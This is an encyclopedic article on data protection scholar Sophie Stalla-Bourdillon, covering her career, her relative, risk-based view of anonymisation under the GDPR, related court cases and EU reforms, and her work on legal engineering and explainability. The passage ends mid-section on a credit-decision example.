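# Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon: career and work in data protection law

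## Career: legal training, Southampton, Immuta and Brussels

Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon is a scholar of information technology law who works mainly on data protection. She co-directs the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), and is a visiting professor at the University of Southampton, where she held a chair until 2022. She also worked for six years at Immuta, a company that makes data governance software. Much of her writing concerns how legal rules apply to actual datasets, which matters to the regulation of data and AI. For example, a firm that wants to train a model on hospital records must know whether the law still treats those records as information about people, and must then build its systems to meet any duties that follow.

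The law behind most of this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied since 2018, and an amended version is still part of UK law. The GDPR covers only personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the example above, the firm that chooses to train the model would normally be a controller.

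### Training and early work on online marketplaces

Stalla-Bourdillon has a master's degree in English and North-American business law from Panthéon-Sorbonne University in Paris and an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, from Cornell Law School, according to her International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile, *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*. Her early publications dealt with private international law rather than data protection. Private international law determines which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute and which country's law they apply.

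She wrote the last of the twelve chapters in *The Regulatory Function of European Private Law* (2009), edited by Cafaggi and Muir Watt. The editors asked whether European private law does, and should, pursue regulatory aims beyond integrating the market. Each of the book's four parts ends with a chapter on conflicts between legal systems, and hers closes the part on e-commerce. She discusses how to divide the power to regulate online marketplaces and what private international law can contribute.

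In *Regulating the electronic marketplace through extraterritorial legislation* (2010), an article in the *International Review of Law, Computers and Technology*, she examined French judgments against Google and eBay. She thought the problem was that too many states claimed their laws applied to the same conduct, and she considered it an illusion that the internet lies beyond their reach.

Someone who suffers harm may usually sue in the place where the harm occurs. A web page is visible almost everywhere, so a French trademark owner could argue that an auction listing seen in France had done damage there, and sue in a French court. The court would then generally apply French law, because the law of the place of harm governed most torts and the law of the country of protection governed trademarks. Courts in other countries could reason the same way about the same page, leaving the operator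 answerable to all of them. Some French judges asked for more than visibility, such as a sign that the site was aimed at the French public. That narrows the problem but does not remove it, since a large marketplace is aimed at the public in many countries at once.

On 30 June 2008 the Paris commercial court ordered eBay to pay about €19.2 million to Louis Vuitton Malletier and €16.3 million to Christian Dior Couture. A month later a Brussels court treated eBay as a hosting provider. The EU's e-commerce Directive of 2000 shields hosting providers from liability for users' content as long as they do not know that it is illegal. This contrast supports her complaint better than the size of the awards does, because the result seemed to depend a good deal on where the claimant had sued.

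She was most worried for intermediaries, the companies that stand between a sender and a receiver, because national law could hold them liable for what other people did. She also noted that their position potentially gives them the power to organise relations between their users. This was an early form of her continuing interest in platforms.

Some of the French disputes over Google had meanwhile gone to the EU's highest court, now the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Google let advertisers buy keywords that matched other firms' trademarks, and Louis Vuitton was among the trademark owners that objected. The Court ruled on 23 March 2010, leaving national judges to decide whether Google's role was neutral enough for the hosting exemption. Stalla-Bourdillon responded in *Uniformity v. Diversity of Internet Intermediaries' Liability Regime* (2011), doubting that the ruling gave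 those judges clear guidance.

The article uses the legal scholar Christian Joerges's distinction between three kinds of conflict. A vertical conflict is between EU law and national law, and EU law prevails. A horizontal conflict is between the laws of two member states. A diagonal conflict arises where the EU has the power to regulate one aspect of a problem and member states have the power to regulate another. Online intermediaries raise diagonal conflicts because the exemption for hosts is European, while much of the law that makes someone liable in the first place is national. Stalla-Bourdillon argued that a single ruling from above settles only the vertical conflict, and that the other two would persist until national courts began to take account of one another's reasoning. She did not expect uniform law and thought it futile to wait for it.

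Privacy became more visible in Stalla-Bourdillon's published work a few years later, when she co-wrote the book *Privacy vs. Security* (Springer, 2014). From the middle of the decade she also wrote often for the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media. When the French Constitutional Council ruled on a new intelligence law in July 2015, she compared its decision unfavourably with an English High Court judgment and wondered whether "useless tautology" had replaced legal reasoning. In another post she asked what European judges meant by mass surveillance. She also continued to write about intermediaries, returning in one post to the Google and Louis Vuitton case to consider copyright, trademarks and data protection together. In 2018 she was still criticising the European Commission's attempts to deal with illegal content, including a recommendation that, she pointed out, was not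 strictly binding on anyone.

### Southampton

By the time of the 2011 article she was a lecturer in information technology and intellectual property law at Southampton. According to the University of Southampton, Stephen Saxby, who taught there from 1977 to 2016, launched Britain's first undergraduate course in computer law in 1980. In 2006 he co-founded the Institute for Law and the Web (ILAWS), a research centre he later directed. The centre was formally launched in autumn 2007. Guadamuz (2007), in *ILAWS launch*, recalls an introductory lecture by Chris Reed on the legal side of online business.

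ILAWS studied the legal problems and opportunities that come with the internet, the web and digital technology. Its members wrote textbooks and journal articles and worked with colleagues in cyber security, psychology and web science. Stalla-Bourdillon was its director by December 2014, when the University of Southampton advertised her talk on whether people have a right to digital identity in *A right to digital identity Seminar* (2014). She led both ILAWS and its sister centre, iCLIC, until November 2018. Eleonora Rosati, an intellectual property lawyer, succeeded her, as the university announced in *Dr Eleonora Rosati is the new Director of iCLIC/ILAWS* (2018).

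The centres' events in this period included the first iCLIC conference, held in September 2015, on the liability of online intermediaries. Representatives of the European Commission were expected to attend. The barristers' chambers 8 New Square announced a talk there by Jaani Riordan on *Delfi v Estonia*, a European Court of Human Rights case about a news site's responsibility for its readers' comments. Two years later, Stalla-Bourdillon and Rosati organised a roundtable at the European Parliament with Julia Reda, then a member, on the coming reform of EU copyright law. The university reported on it in *Law academics join Brussels roundtable discussions on forthcoming EU copyright reform* (2018).

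She was still a lecturer in December 2014. The university's report on the roundtable, dated 22 January 2018, lists her as an associate professor, and its announcement about Rosati, dated 26 November 2018, lists her as Professor of Information Technology Law and Data Governance. If both titles are correct, she became a full professor between those dates. On her current staff page, the University of Southampton describes this part of her career as a decade as a "tenured track professor", an American term. In British terms, she was first a lecturer for several years, and she held the full chair for about four.

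She also worked in web science, the study of the web as a social and technical system, and co-directed the university's Web Science Institute. The IAPP profile uses the present tense for this role, but an Immuta biography written while she still held the chair uses "has been", so she had probably stepped down by 2022. The same biography lists her as a member of Southampton's Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence. The sources give no exact dates for either post.

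This side of her work also led to the one prize on her staff page, the best paper award at the 2016 ACM Web Science conference in Hannover. *Identity Assurance in the UK* won the award. Its first author was Niko Tsakalakis, then a first-year student at Southampton's doctoral centre for web science, and his supervisors, Kieron O'Hara and Stalla-Bourdillon, were the co-authors. The university credited the award to Tsakalakis in *Web Science CDT Student wins Best Paper Award at Web Science 2016* (2016), which seems fair, though the subject was plainly close to Stalla-Bourdillon's own work. The paper examines the technical design of the UK's system for confirming who someone is online and its legal position under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification.

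She worked with computer scientists on several topics, including digital identity. According to her staff page, she led the legal side of many joint projects with EU and UK research funding. The University of Southampton lists her as a researcher on Data Pitch, a project under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. She is not among the fellows of The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, listed in the university's *Southampton academics named as Fellows of The Alan Turing Institute* (2018) or *Thirty colleagues appointed as Turing Fellows for 2021-22 academic year* (2021).

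### Immuta and the journal

While she was a professor at Southampton, Stalla-Bourdillon was also Senior Privacy Counsel and Legal Engineer at Immuta. She led the company's legal engineering team, which worked on translating legal requirements into rules that software can apply, and ran its Immuta Scholar programme. Biographies from after 2022 list her as Principal Legal Engineer at Immuta Research.

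According to her biographies, Stalla-Bourdillon spent six years at Immuta, but they differ on which years. The University of Southampton's staff page still listed her there in June 2024, and she has since left. If the page was up to date, she joined between the middle of 2018 and 2020 and left between the middle of 2024 and 2026. The earlier end of each range looks more likely, though this is a guess based on the timing of her other posts.

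Stalla-Bourdillon wrote her papers on automating compliance while working for both a university and a company that made software for that purpose. This overlap is relevant when reading the papers, though it does not count against their arguments. It also gave her a view of how companies handle data that few law professors have.

Stalla-Bourdillon's other large commitment in this period was editing *Computer Law and Security Review*. Saxby had founded the journal in 1985 as *Computer Law and Security Report* and edited it alone for 33 years, at six issues a year. It was renamed in 2010. In 2018 it reached its 200th issue and ranked first among technology law journals on Google Scholar. Saxby then retired and Stalla-Bourdillon succeeded him as editor-in-chief, so the ranking reflects his editorship more than hers.

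She has since stepped down as editor-in-chief. Southampton now lists her as the journal's honorary consulting editor, and *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*, a speaker biography from the conference series Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), lists her as honorary editor. The biography gives her time as editor-in-chief as "almost a decade", but she started in 2018, so it could be about eight years at most. Her Southampton page still listed her in the post in June 2024, so six to eight years is a safer estimate. She still writes for the journal, which accepted her co-written article on EU data governance law in February 2026.

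### Brussels and advisory work

Stalla-Bourdillon moved to Brussels over the winter of 2022–23. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel dates her visiting professorship at Southampton from 1 October 2022, which is also the best available evidence of when her chair there ended. On 10 March 2023 she returned to Southampton to give a research seminar on data protection in practice. The university's Law and Technology Centre lists her in its past events as a visiting professor from the Brussels Privacy Hub, so she probably had her position in Brussels by then. She became the Hub's co-director during 2023.

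The Hub is part of LSTS, a larger VUB research group. She is also Professor of IT Law at the university and continues to contribute to the data protection module at Southampton. The LSTS profile of her, Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*, still lists the Immuta job and the editorship as current. CERRE's *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*, her profile at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, does the same and also lists an item from September 2024 on the global governance of cross-border data flows.

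Her research interests now include platform and AI regulation as well as data protection, and a good part of her recent activity is for people outside law faculties. In January 2026, for instance, she spoke at a summit on health data privacy, and in March she was one of three chairs of a two-day event on whether EU digital regulation is effective.

Her biographies credit her with expert advisory work on law and data privacy for the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The number of biographies adds little support, because most of them give the OSCE the same wrong name, "Organisation for the Cooperation and Security in Europe", which suggests that they all go back to one original text. There is no particular reason to doubt the roles, but the biographies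 do not describe what she did in them, and their length is unknown.

Stalla-Bourdillon is a member of the special panel that advises Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, on child online safety. According to VUB, she took part in the panel's second meeting on 16 April 2026. The Commission work mentioned in her biographies cannot be this panel, because the same wording already appeared in her IAPP profile when she was co-directing the Web Science Institute.

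## When data counts as anonymous: her central legal argument

A hospital that wants to share patient records with outside researchers can replace each name with a code. For about ten years, Stalla-Bourdillon has written about whether the law should still treat these records as personal data. If it does, the researchers need a legal basis for using the records, must keep them secure and must respect the patients' rights over them. Otherwise, the GDPR does not apply to their use of the records.

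Data counts as anonymous if people are not identifiable, meaning that no one could single them out from the data by means reasonably likely to be used. This wording comes from recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble. Anonymisation changes the data, or the conditions under which someone holds it, until people are no longer identifiable. Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes and keeps the information needed to reverse this somewhere else.

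Coded data can be much easier to re-identify than it looks. In *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (2025), Stalla-Bourdillon describes how Doctissimo, a French health website, claimed to have anonymised its users' quiz results. Its contractor had hashed the users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices online. A hash function turns each input into a string of characters and always gives the same string for the same input. Since the number of possible IP addresses is limited, Doctissimo could have hashed them all and looked for matches. The French data protection authority rejected Doctissimo's claim in 2023.

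Lawyers have read the test in two ways. On the absolute reading, data stay personal as long as anyone could identify the person, so the hospital's coded records are personal for everyone while the hospital keeps the originals. On the relative reading, the answer depends on who holds the data, what other information they can obtain and what controls they work under. The same records could then be personal for the hospital and anonymous for the researchers. Stalla-Bourdillon favours a relative reading, but a stricter one than many companies would like.

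### The argument with Alison Knight

She set out her position in *Anonymous data v. Personal data*, an article she wrote with Alison Knight, published in a 2016 volume of the *Wisconsin International Law Journal*. They were responding mainly to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that later became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

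They first argue that the legal test concerns risk. Recital 26 considers only the means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used, so data does not remain subject to data protection law merely because someone could possibly reverse the process. The Working Party accepted this in places. Elsewhere it seemed to want a near-zero chance of re-identification, and it said that data could not be anonymous until the controller had destroyed the original dataset.

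Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight thought this inconsistent. A controller can keep the original data separate and use security measures and contracts to make sure the recipient never accesses it. They argued that the altered dataset should then count as anonymous, at least in the recipient's hands.

The next premise is that the definition of personal data already depends on context. In *YS*, a 2014 case about residence permits, the CJEU held that an applicant's details were personal data but that an official's legal analysis of the application was not. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, it held that a person is not identifiable if identification is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. They reasoned that if the category of personal data depends on context, so does the category of anonymous data.

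Context also changes, so anonymous information can become personal again, for example if someone publishes a second dataset that links to the first or a recipient finds a new purpose for the data. Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight therefore objected to what they called a static approach, under which the controller can forget about data after anonymising them and the recipient has no duties either.

Under their alternative, the "dynamic approach", the original controller continues to monitor the conditions in which others hold the data after its release. Recipients have to behave responsibly, and if anonymity depends on their security measures, a contract should require them to maintain those measures. If identification becomes reasonably likely, the GDPR applies again, which the authors expected would deter people from attempting it.

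The duty to keep watch is the least secure part of the argument, and the authors called it "less clear" than the rest. They based it on the fact that whoever first held the data is still a controller. That reasoning works reasonably well when a hospital shares records with one research institute under contract, but less well when the hospital publishes them online, because it has no contract with the people who download them.

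The American legal scholar Paul Ohm, who had similar doubts about releasing data without monitoring them afterwards, recommended in 2010 that the law abandon the distinction between personal and anonymous data. Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight rejected this because the GDPR still applied only to personal data, and because they thought continuing assessment could protect people adequately even though no method removes all risk.

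*Bridging Policy, Regulation and Practice?* (2017), a later techno-legal paper with Runshan Hu, Mu Yang, Valeria Schiavo and Vladimiro Sassone, puts the argument in more technical terms. It separates sanitisation techniques, which alter the data, from contextual controls, which restrict the setting in which people use the data. It argues that the 2014 opinion leads to an over-restrictive result only if sanitisation is considered alone, and that combining the two makes the opinion compatible with a risk-based reading of the GDPR.

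### Profiling, attackers and AI models

In *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, Stalla-Bourdillon breaks identifiability into two properties taken from methods for de-identifying health data. Data are distinguishable if they can separate one person, or a closed group, from everyone else. They are available if someone whose capabilities matter in the situation can combine them with identifying information such as a name or home address.

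The IP addresses in *Breyer* had both properties. They distinguished visitors to German government websites, and after a cyberattack the website operator could get the subscriber's details from the internet provider through the authorities. In *Scania* (2023), vehicle identification numbers were personal data for independent repairers who could link them to an owner, and in that case they were also indirectly personal data for the manufacturer that supplied them.

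*IAB Europe* (2024) concerned strings of characters that recorded people's choices about online advertising. Many users could share a string, but advertising companies could combine it with an IP address. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the judgment as dropping the availability requirement where the expected use involves profiling, meaning automated processing to evaluate a person. On this reading, it is enough that a company can tell one user from another. She welcomed the result because profiling can threaten people's autonomy even if nobody learns their names.

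This is also her reply to the best argument against a context-dependent test. An advertising network may know that a phone's owner has been looking for debt advice, and show that person expensive loans, without knowing who they are. If the code for the phone is not personal data because the network cannot find a name, the GDPR does not cover a practice that can do real harm. In *A landmark ruling without a sequel*, Li (2026) describes the objection that pseudonymisation would become a convenient "escape hatch", particularly for advertising technology. Some scholars would go further and treat targeting itself as a form of identification.

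Stalla-Bourdillon agrees with the critics about the advertising network and keeps the relative test for uses such as medical research. This answers much of the objection, but the law's scope then depends on what counts as profiling. She acknowledges that the regulators' 2018 guidelines do not treat every simple classification of people as profiling. Her reading of *IAB Europe* is also open to doubt. The Court noted that IAB Europe could require its members to hand over identifying information, which looks like an ordinary finding that the information was available to it. She says it is "not entirely clear" that the Court departed from *Breyer*.

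She also criticizes the Court's case law for looking mainly at the data's intended recipients. In her view, a proper risk assessment would include hackers and other unintended attackers. She points to the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which asks whether a reasonably competent "motivated intruder" could identify someone. She puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the data are anonymous.

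Regulators can be stricter than she is. In 2023 the Italian authority considered THIN, a project that collected patient data from family doctors. The company blocked any record that appeared fewer than ten times in the data and commissioned tests of the re-identification risk, but the authority still found the risk of singling people out too high. Stalla-Bourdillon thought the authority's approach "arguably very restrictive" where other controls were in place. She also noticed that doctors seemed to receive information back about their own patients, which made it hard to argue that no profiling was happening.

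Her paper then discusses EDPB Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, which considers whether an AI model can be anonymous. A model is a set of numerical parameters, but it can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them in response to the right prompt. The EDPB said that a model designed to provide information about people in its training data is not anonymous. Whether other models are anonymous depends on the case, and a model that may have memorised personal data might not be. Merely storing such a model could then count as processing personal data.

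Stalla-Bourdillon found support for her approach in the EDPB's opinion. The EDPB confirmed that the 2014 opinion offers two alternative routes to anonymity. A controller can address all three listed risks (singling out, linking records and inferring information), or it can thoroughly evaluate the remaining risk of identification. The EDPB also told regulators to consider unintended third parties, and to expect different levels of testing for public models and models with restricted access. It did not say that developers must destroy their training data.

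She was less happy with its suggestion that the GDPR no longer applies to a model's operation if the developer processes personal data unlawfully but then successfully anonymises the model. She doubted that this route would often be viable, because whether a model counts as anonymous can depend on who holds it, and she thought it could be unfair.

### *EDPS v SRB*

The CJEU ruled on coded data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution in June 2017. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

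In *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025), Stalla-Bourdillon describes who held which data. People first registered with proof of identity, and only a few SRB staff could see this information. Each comment then received a random 33-character code. The SRB staff who handled the comments could not trace the codes back to names, but the SRB as an organisation held both the comments and the registration data. Deloitte received filtered and grouped comments with their codes but had no access to the registration data.

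Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed and treated Deloitte as a recipient of personal data. The EU's General Court partly annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed. The dispute fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data essentially as the GDPR does.

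The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB. They related to their authors because they expressed the authors' opinions, and the SRB could identify the authors when it collected the comments. The SRB therefore had to tell the authors who would receive the data, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

The Court held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could not undo the measures that separated the comments from names, and if those measures actually prevented it from identifying people by other means, such as checking the comments against other sources.

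The Court sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether Deloitte met these conditions. According to Li, the proceedings there ended when the parties asked to withdraw them. The best-known case on coded data therefore ended without a ruling on whether the data were anonymous for Deloitte, which had received them.

In the version of her identifiability paper published about two months before the judgment, Stalla-Bourdillon argued that the comments should remain personal data for Deloitte because of a "feedback loop", in which the SRB would use what it learned from Deloitte's work to assess the situation of people it could identify. The Court did not adopt this argument. It also declined to consider whether Deloitte was a processor, a body that handles data on a controller's behalf. After the judgment, she wrote only that one could "try to argue" that Deloitte had held personal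 data.

She still thought the judgment better reasoned than the General Court's, and warned companies not to conclude that coding always makes data anonymous for the recipient. One weakness, she said, was that the Court again concentrated on the expected recipient and overlooked attackers. The judgment also left open whether a unique record is enough to make data personal. Some of the comments sent to Deloitte were unique, but the Court did not treat this as relevant. She considered that sensible, provided regulators confirm that distinguishing people is enough to make data personal in cases of profiling.

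In *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (March 2026), she looked at how national courts were dealing with the issue. In the British case, attackers had taken the details of more than 5.6 million payment cards from the retailer DSG. For most cards they had the number and expiry date but no name. DSG argued that these details were not personal data in the attackers' hands, so its duty to keep personal data secure did not cover their theft. The Upper Tribunal agreed, but in February 2026 the Court of Appeal held that DSG had to protect the data, even from attackers who could not identify the customers, because DSG itself could.

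The French case, decided the same month, concerned a company that held data on 13.4 million medical consultations under about 4 million patient codes, along with some 78 million customer identifiers from pharmacies. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, agreed with the regulator that the data were personal, even though nobody had identified anyone. Ages, illnesses, prescriptions and dates made it possible to reconstruct a patient's path through the health system with ordinary spreadsheet software.

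Stalla-Bourdillon concluded that the courts were right to be cautious. Both judgments fit her reading, but they reject weak claims and give little idea of what a successful claim would look like.

### The EDPB's new guidelines

The EDPB has dealt with pseudonymisation separately from anonymisation, and adopted draft guidelines on it on 16 January 2025. Stalla-Bourdillon discussed them in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (2025). One passage in the guidelines seems close to the absolute reading, because it treats coded data as personal if the controller "or another person" could reasonably combine them with the missing information. In her commentary on *EDPS v SRB*, she interprets the passage more narrowly, saying that the assessment should cover every relevant attacker but may sometimes leave out a controller that can be trusted. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on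 stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) records that the EDPB was still working on the text in February 2026, when it published feedback from an event with 115 participants.

The EDPB has moved clearly towards the relative reading of anonymisation. It says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, that information may be anonymous for some entities and not for others. A controller can assess each relevant entity separately, or use a simpler method that ignores differences in the entities' capabilities and may treat more data as personal than the law requires.

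Under either method, the controller asks whether a record can be isolated, whether it can be linked to other data, and whether it allows inferences about a person. If the answer to all three is no, the data are anonymous; otherwise they need further analysis. Stalla-Bourdillon had read the 2014 opinion in much the same way.

The EDPB also closes off one way of avoiding the GDPR by requiring an agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's behalf to treat them as personal data whenever the retailer can identify the customers. If an independent research institute receives coded hospital records for its own purposes, whether they are personal data can be assessed from the institute's position. The rule for agencies would achieve part of what she wanted from the feedback loop, but only where the recipient works on the controller's behalf.

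The draft also defines identification as distinguishing a person in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which is close to what she and the critics wanted for profiling.

digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, a broadly favourable commentary, finds the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation legally sound but hard to use. The guidelines' list of who might try to identify someone runs from rogue employees to foreign intelligence agencies, and a small company may struggle to know which of them matter. The same complaint could be made about Stalla-Bourdillon's insistence on considering attackers. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

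### The Digital Omnibus

Meanwhile, the European Commission had tried to settle the question by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have added to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could. The proposal would also have let the Commission specify when coded data stop being personal for certain entities.

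The Commission presented the change as a restatement of the Court's case law. Supporters of the change saw it as a needed correction to overcautious regulators. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) argued that the regulators' "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary.

In *Déjà vu in data protection law* (2025), Stalla-Bourdillon replied that the Commission had taken a few sentences from *EDPS v SRB* and left out others that were just as important. The Court had said that pseudonymisation may prevent identification "depending on the circumstances of the case". The proposal focused on the abilities of whoever held the data. A company could therefore argue that it lacked the skills to identify anyone, without having to show that it had protected the data from people who had those skills. It could make the same argument even if it was profiling people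 or working for a controller who knew their names.

She also thought the proposal would leave the EU with a weaker test than several other jurisdictions. California requires a business to bind recipients by contract and to commit publicly not to re-identify people. In Quebec, a qualified person must supervise the anonymisation, and the organisation must keep a register and reassess the data periodically. The expert route in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is a less clear contrast because, as she acknowledges, it also appears to cover only the expected recipient. But it requires a qualified expert to find that the risk is very small and to document the reasons.

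The EDPB and the EDPS also objected, in their joint opinion 2/2026. According to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they said that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not decide by implementing act what stops being personal data. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had dropped both changes from its draft by late February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The outcome matched what Stalla-Bourdillon had argued for, though the joint opinion is a more likely cause than her article.

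The relative reading has since returned to the negotiations in a narrower form. In a paper on a proposed Article 29a, the Council of the EU planned to move part of recital 26 into the main text of the GDPR and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying individuals. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a draft of 3 September went further, treating coded data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

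The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. Negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. On 19 November, a year after the Commission's proposal, a coalition of civil society groups was still urging EU legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

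## Turning legal duties into software: legal engineering and explainable decisions

In a large company, staff and programs may request personal data thousands of times a day, and lawyers cannot check every request for GDPR compliance. At Immuta, Stalla-Bourdillon worked on how much of this review can be automated. Her research at Southampton addressed related questions about automated decisions and data sharing between organisations.

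A lawyer giving ordinary advice explains what the law requires and leaves the client's staff to apply it. A legal engineer also works out which parts of the requirement a computer can check, and helps write them as rules that run on every request. In a blog post from about 2017, before Stalla-Bourdillon joined the company, Immuta described this as "viewing legal regulations as software requirements". Its team planned, for example, to break the GDPR down into logic that a machine could execute, and to see how far other countries' data laws overlapped with it.

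When Immuta announced her appointment, it named two other legal engineers, Andrew Burt and Daniel Wu. Her colleague Alec Gannon, who interviewed her in about spring 2023, wrote that she had been there for more than four years, so she probably joined by early 2019.

### From a legal duty to an access rule

Much of her writing for Immuta concerned data protection by design, the duty in Article 25 of the GDPR to build safeguards into a system from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed the broader idea of privacy by design in the 1990s. The GDPR made it a legal duty, punishable by a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

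Article 25 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures but gives few examples. In *Data protection by design and data analytics* (2019), an article for practitioners, Stalla-Bourdillon argued that the best-known academic methods did not help much. They were written for software developers, and their lists of privacy threats did not match the GDPR's principles, so a compliance team could not easily use them to show that it had followed the law. She preferred a German model that matches practical measures to each principle.

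She set out a similar scheme in *Privacy by Design* (2019), a white paper for Immuta. Each legal principle becomes a task, and each task gets one or more controls. Some controls are procedures for people to follow and others run automatically, and she recommended combining the two.

An analyst at a phone company might want customer records to find out why people cancel their contracts. Under Stalla-Bourdillon's scheme, the manager responsible for the project first states this purpose, and compliance staff check that it is legitimate. The analyst then says which data she needs. The principle of data minimisation allows her only what is necessary for the purpose, so the software masks the rest by hiding names and bank details and rounding ages to the nearest ten years.

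Purpose limitation is the principle that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. The software enforces it with an access rule that opens a table of personal data only to people working on the approved project. If an employee in marketing wants the same records to target advertisements, the software refuses the request until someone approves a new purpose. It also logs who ran each query, when and for what purpose, which helps the company meet its duty of accountability because an auditor can check the log later.

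Immuta sold software for the automated parts of this process. Stalla-Bourdillon described it to Gannon as a tool for governing access to data and creating the audit trail. The software also offered more elaborate forms of masking, including k-anonymisation, which makes details such as age and postcode less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others on those details.

Another was randomised response, which changes some answers at random. Suppose each customer's yes-or-no answer has a one-half chance of staying the same and is otherwise replaced by a yes or no chosen by a fair coin toss. If the true share of yeses is π, the expected share in the altered data is π/2 + 1/4. An analyst who sees 35% yeses can estimate the true share as 20% without knowing whether any particular answer is real.

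In the practitioner article, Stalla-Bourdillon called "legal tech solutions or trusted architectures" the best way to apply controls across many projects. Her trusted architecture had separate layers for access, each project's rules and auditing, which is close to what Immuta was selling at the time. The article named both her employers, so readers could see the connection. Her main reason was that a shared system reduces how often data are moved, whereas sending data to an outside analyst increases it. This is plausible, but she gave no figures on costs or errors.

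The white paper also presented privacy by design as a common denominator for privacy laws around the world. This description fits Brazil's law well, since it follows the GDPR closely, but is less suited to California's 2018 law, which, as she acknowledged, had no express rule on data minimisation or accuracy. She recommended both there anyway, more for business than legal reasons, because a company that holds less data and keeps it accurate should receive fewer requests from consumers.

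### Privacy and security in machine learning

Access rules work best when someone has to get into a database to learn what it contains. *Warning Signs* (2019) argued that this condition holds less reliably with machine learning, because a model can reveal things about its training data to people who have never seen that data. Stalla-Bourdillon wrote the paper with Brenda Leong of the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Patrick Hall of the software company H2O.ai, and Andrew Burt of Immuta.

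They divided the risks into two groups, the first of which, informational harms, covers leaks. An outsider may be able to work out from a model's answers whether a particular person's records were in the training data. If everyone in the data had the same disease, this would reveal that the person had it too. Sometimes an outsider can also reconstruct part of the data. In one experiment, researchers recovered a recognisable face from a facial recognition system using only the person's name and the system's confidence scores.

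Behavioural harms come from manipulating what a model does, either by inserting false examples into its training data or by giving it misleading input. For example, small stickers on a stop sign caused an image classifier to misread the sign.

The white paper also discussed people whose data was not used to train a model. A model that detects anxiety or depression from a child's voice, for example, could affect any child who speaks near a microphone, so protecting only the people whose data trained it would be too narrow.

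The white paper proposed several layers of protection, on the view that no single one would be enough. Developers could add noise to the training data or keep the data in separate places during training. They could also limit who sees a model's output, monitor for abuse, document how they built the model, and have friendly hackers attack it. Most of these ideas came from other people's research, and the white paper's contribution was to explain them to lawyers and engineers together.

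*Warning Signs* is now mainly of historical interest. It came out before chatbots were widely used, and most of its examples are classification or scoring systems. The concern it raised about models retaining personal data has since become a practical question for regulators, as in the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models, which Stalla-Bourdillon analysed in 2025.

The authors also mentioned a conflict between transparency and security, since researchers had reconstructed a model from explanations of its decisions. Stalla-Bourdillon's later work on explanations mostly did not address the internal workings of the model.

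### Explainability-by-Design

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it does not specify how to produce it. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) proposed planning for explanations when designing a system, by analogy with privacy by design. Stalla-Bourdillon co-wrote the paper with Trung Dong Huynh, Niko Tsakalakis, Ayah Helal and Luc Moreau.

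Their method has three phases. First, a lawyer or other expert lists the explanations that the law or the organisation requires, and specifies the audience, minimum content and a sample text for each. Engineers then build the software to produce them. Finally, the people concerned check whether the explanations are suitable. The paper is mainly about the engineering phase, but Stalla-Bourdillon also co-wrote a classification of explanations for use in the first phase.

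In one of the paper's examples, a bank automatically rejects a credit card application after consulting a credit reference agency. The bank's system logs the data behind the decision, including the application, the records in the credit report and who supplied each record, and sends them to a separate explanation service.

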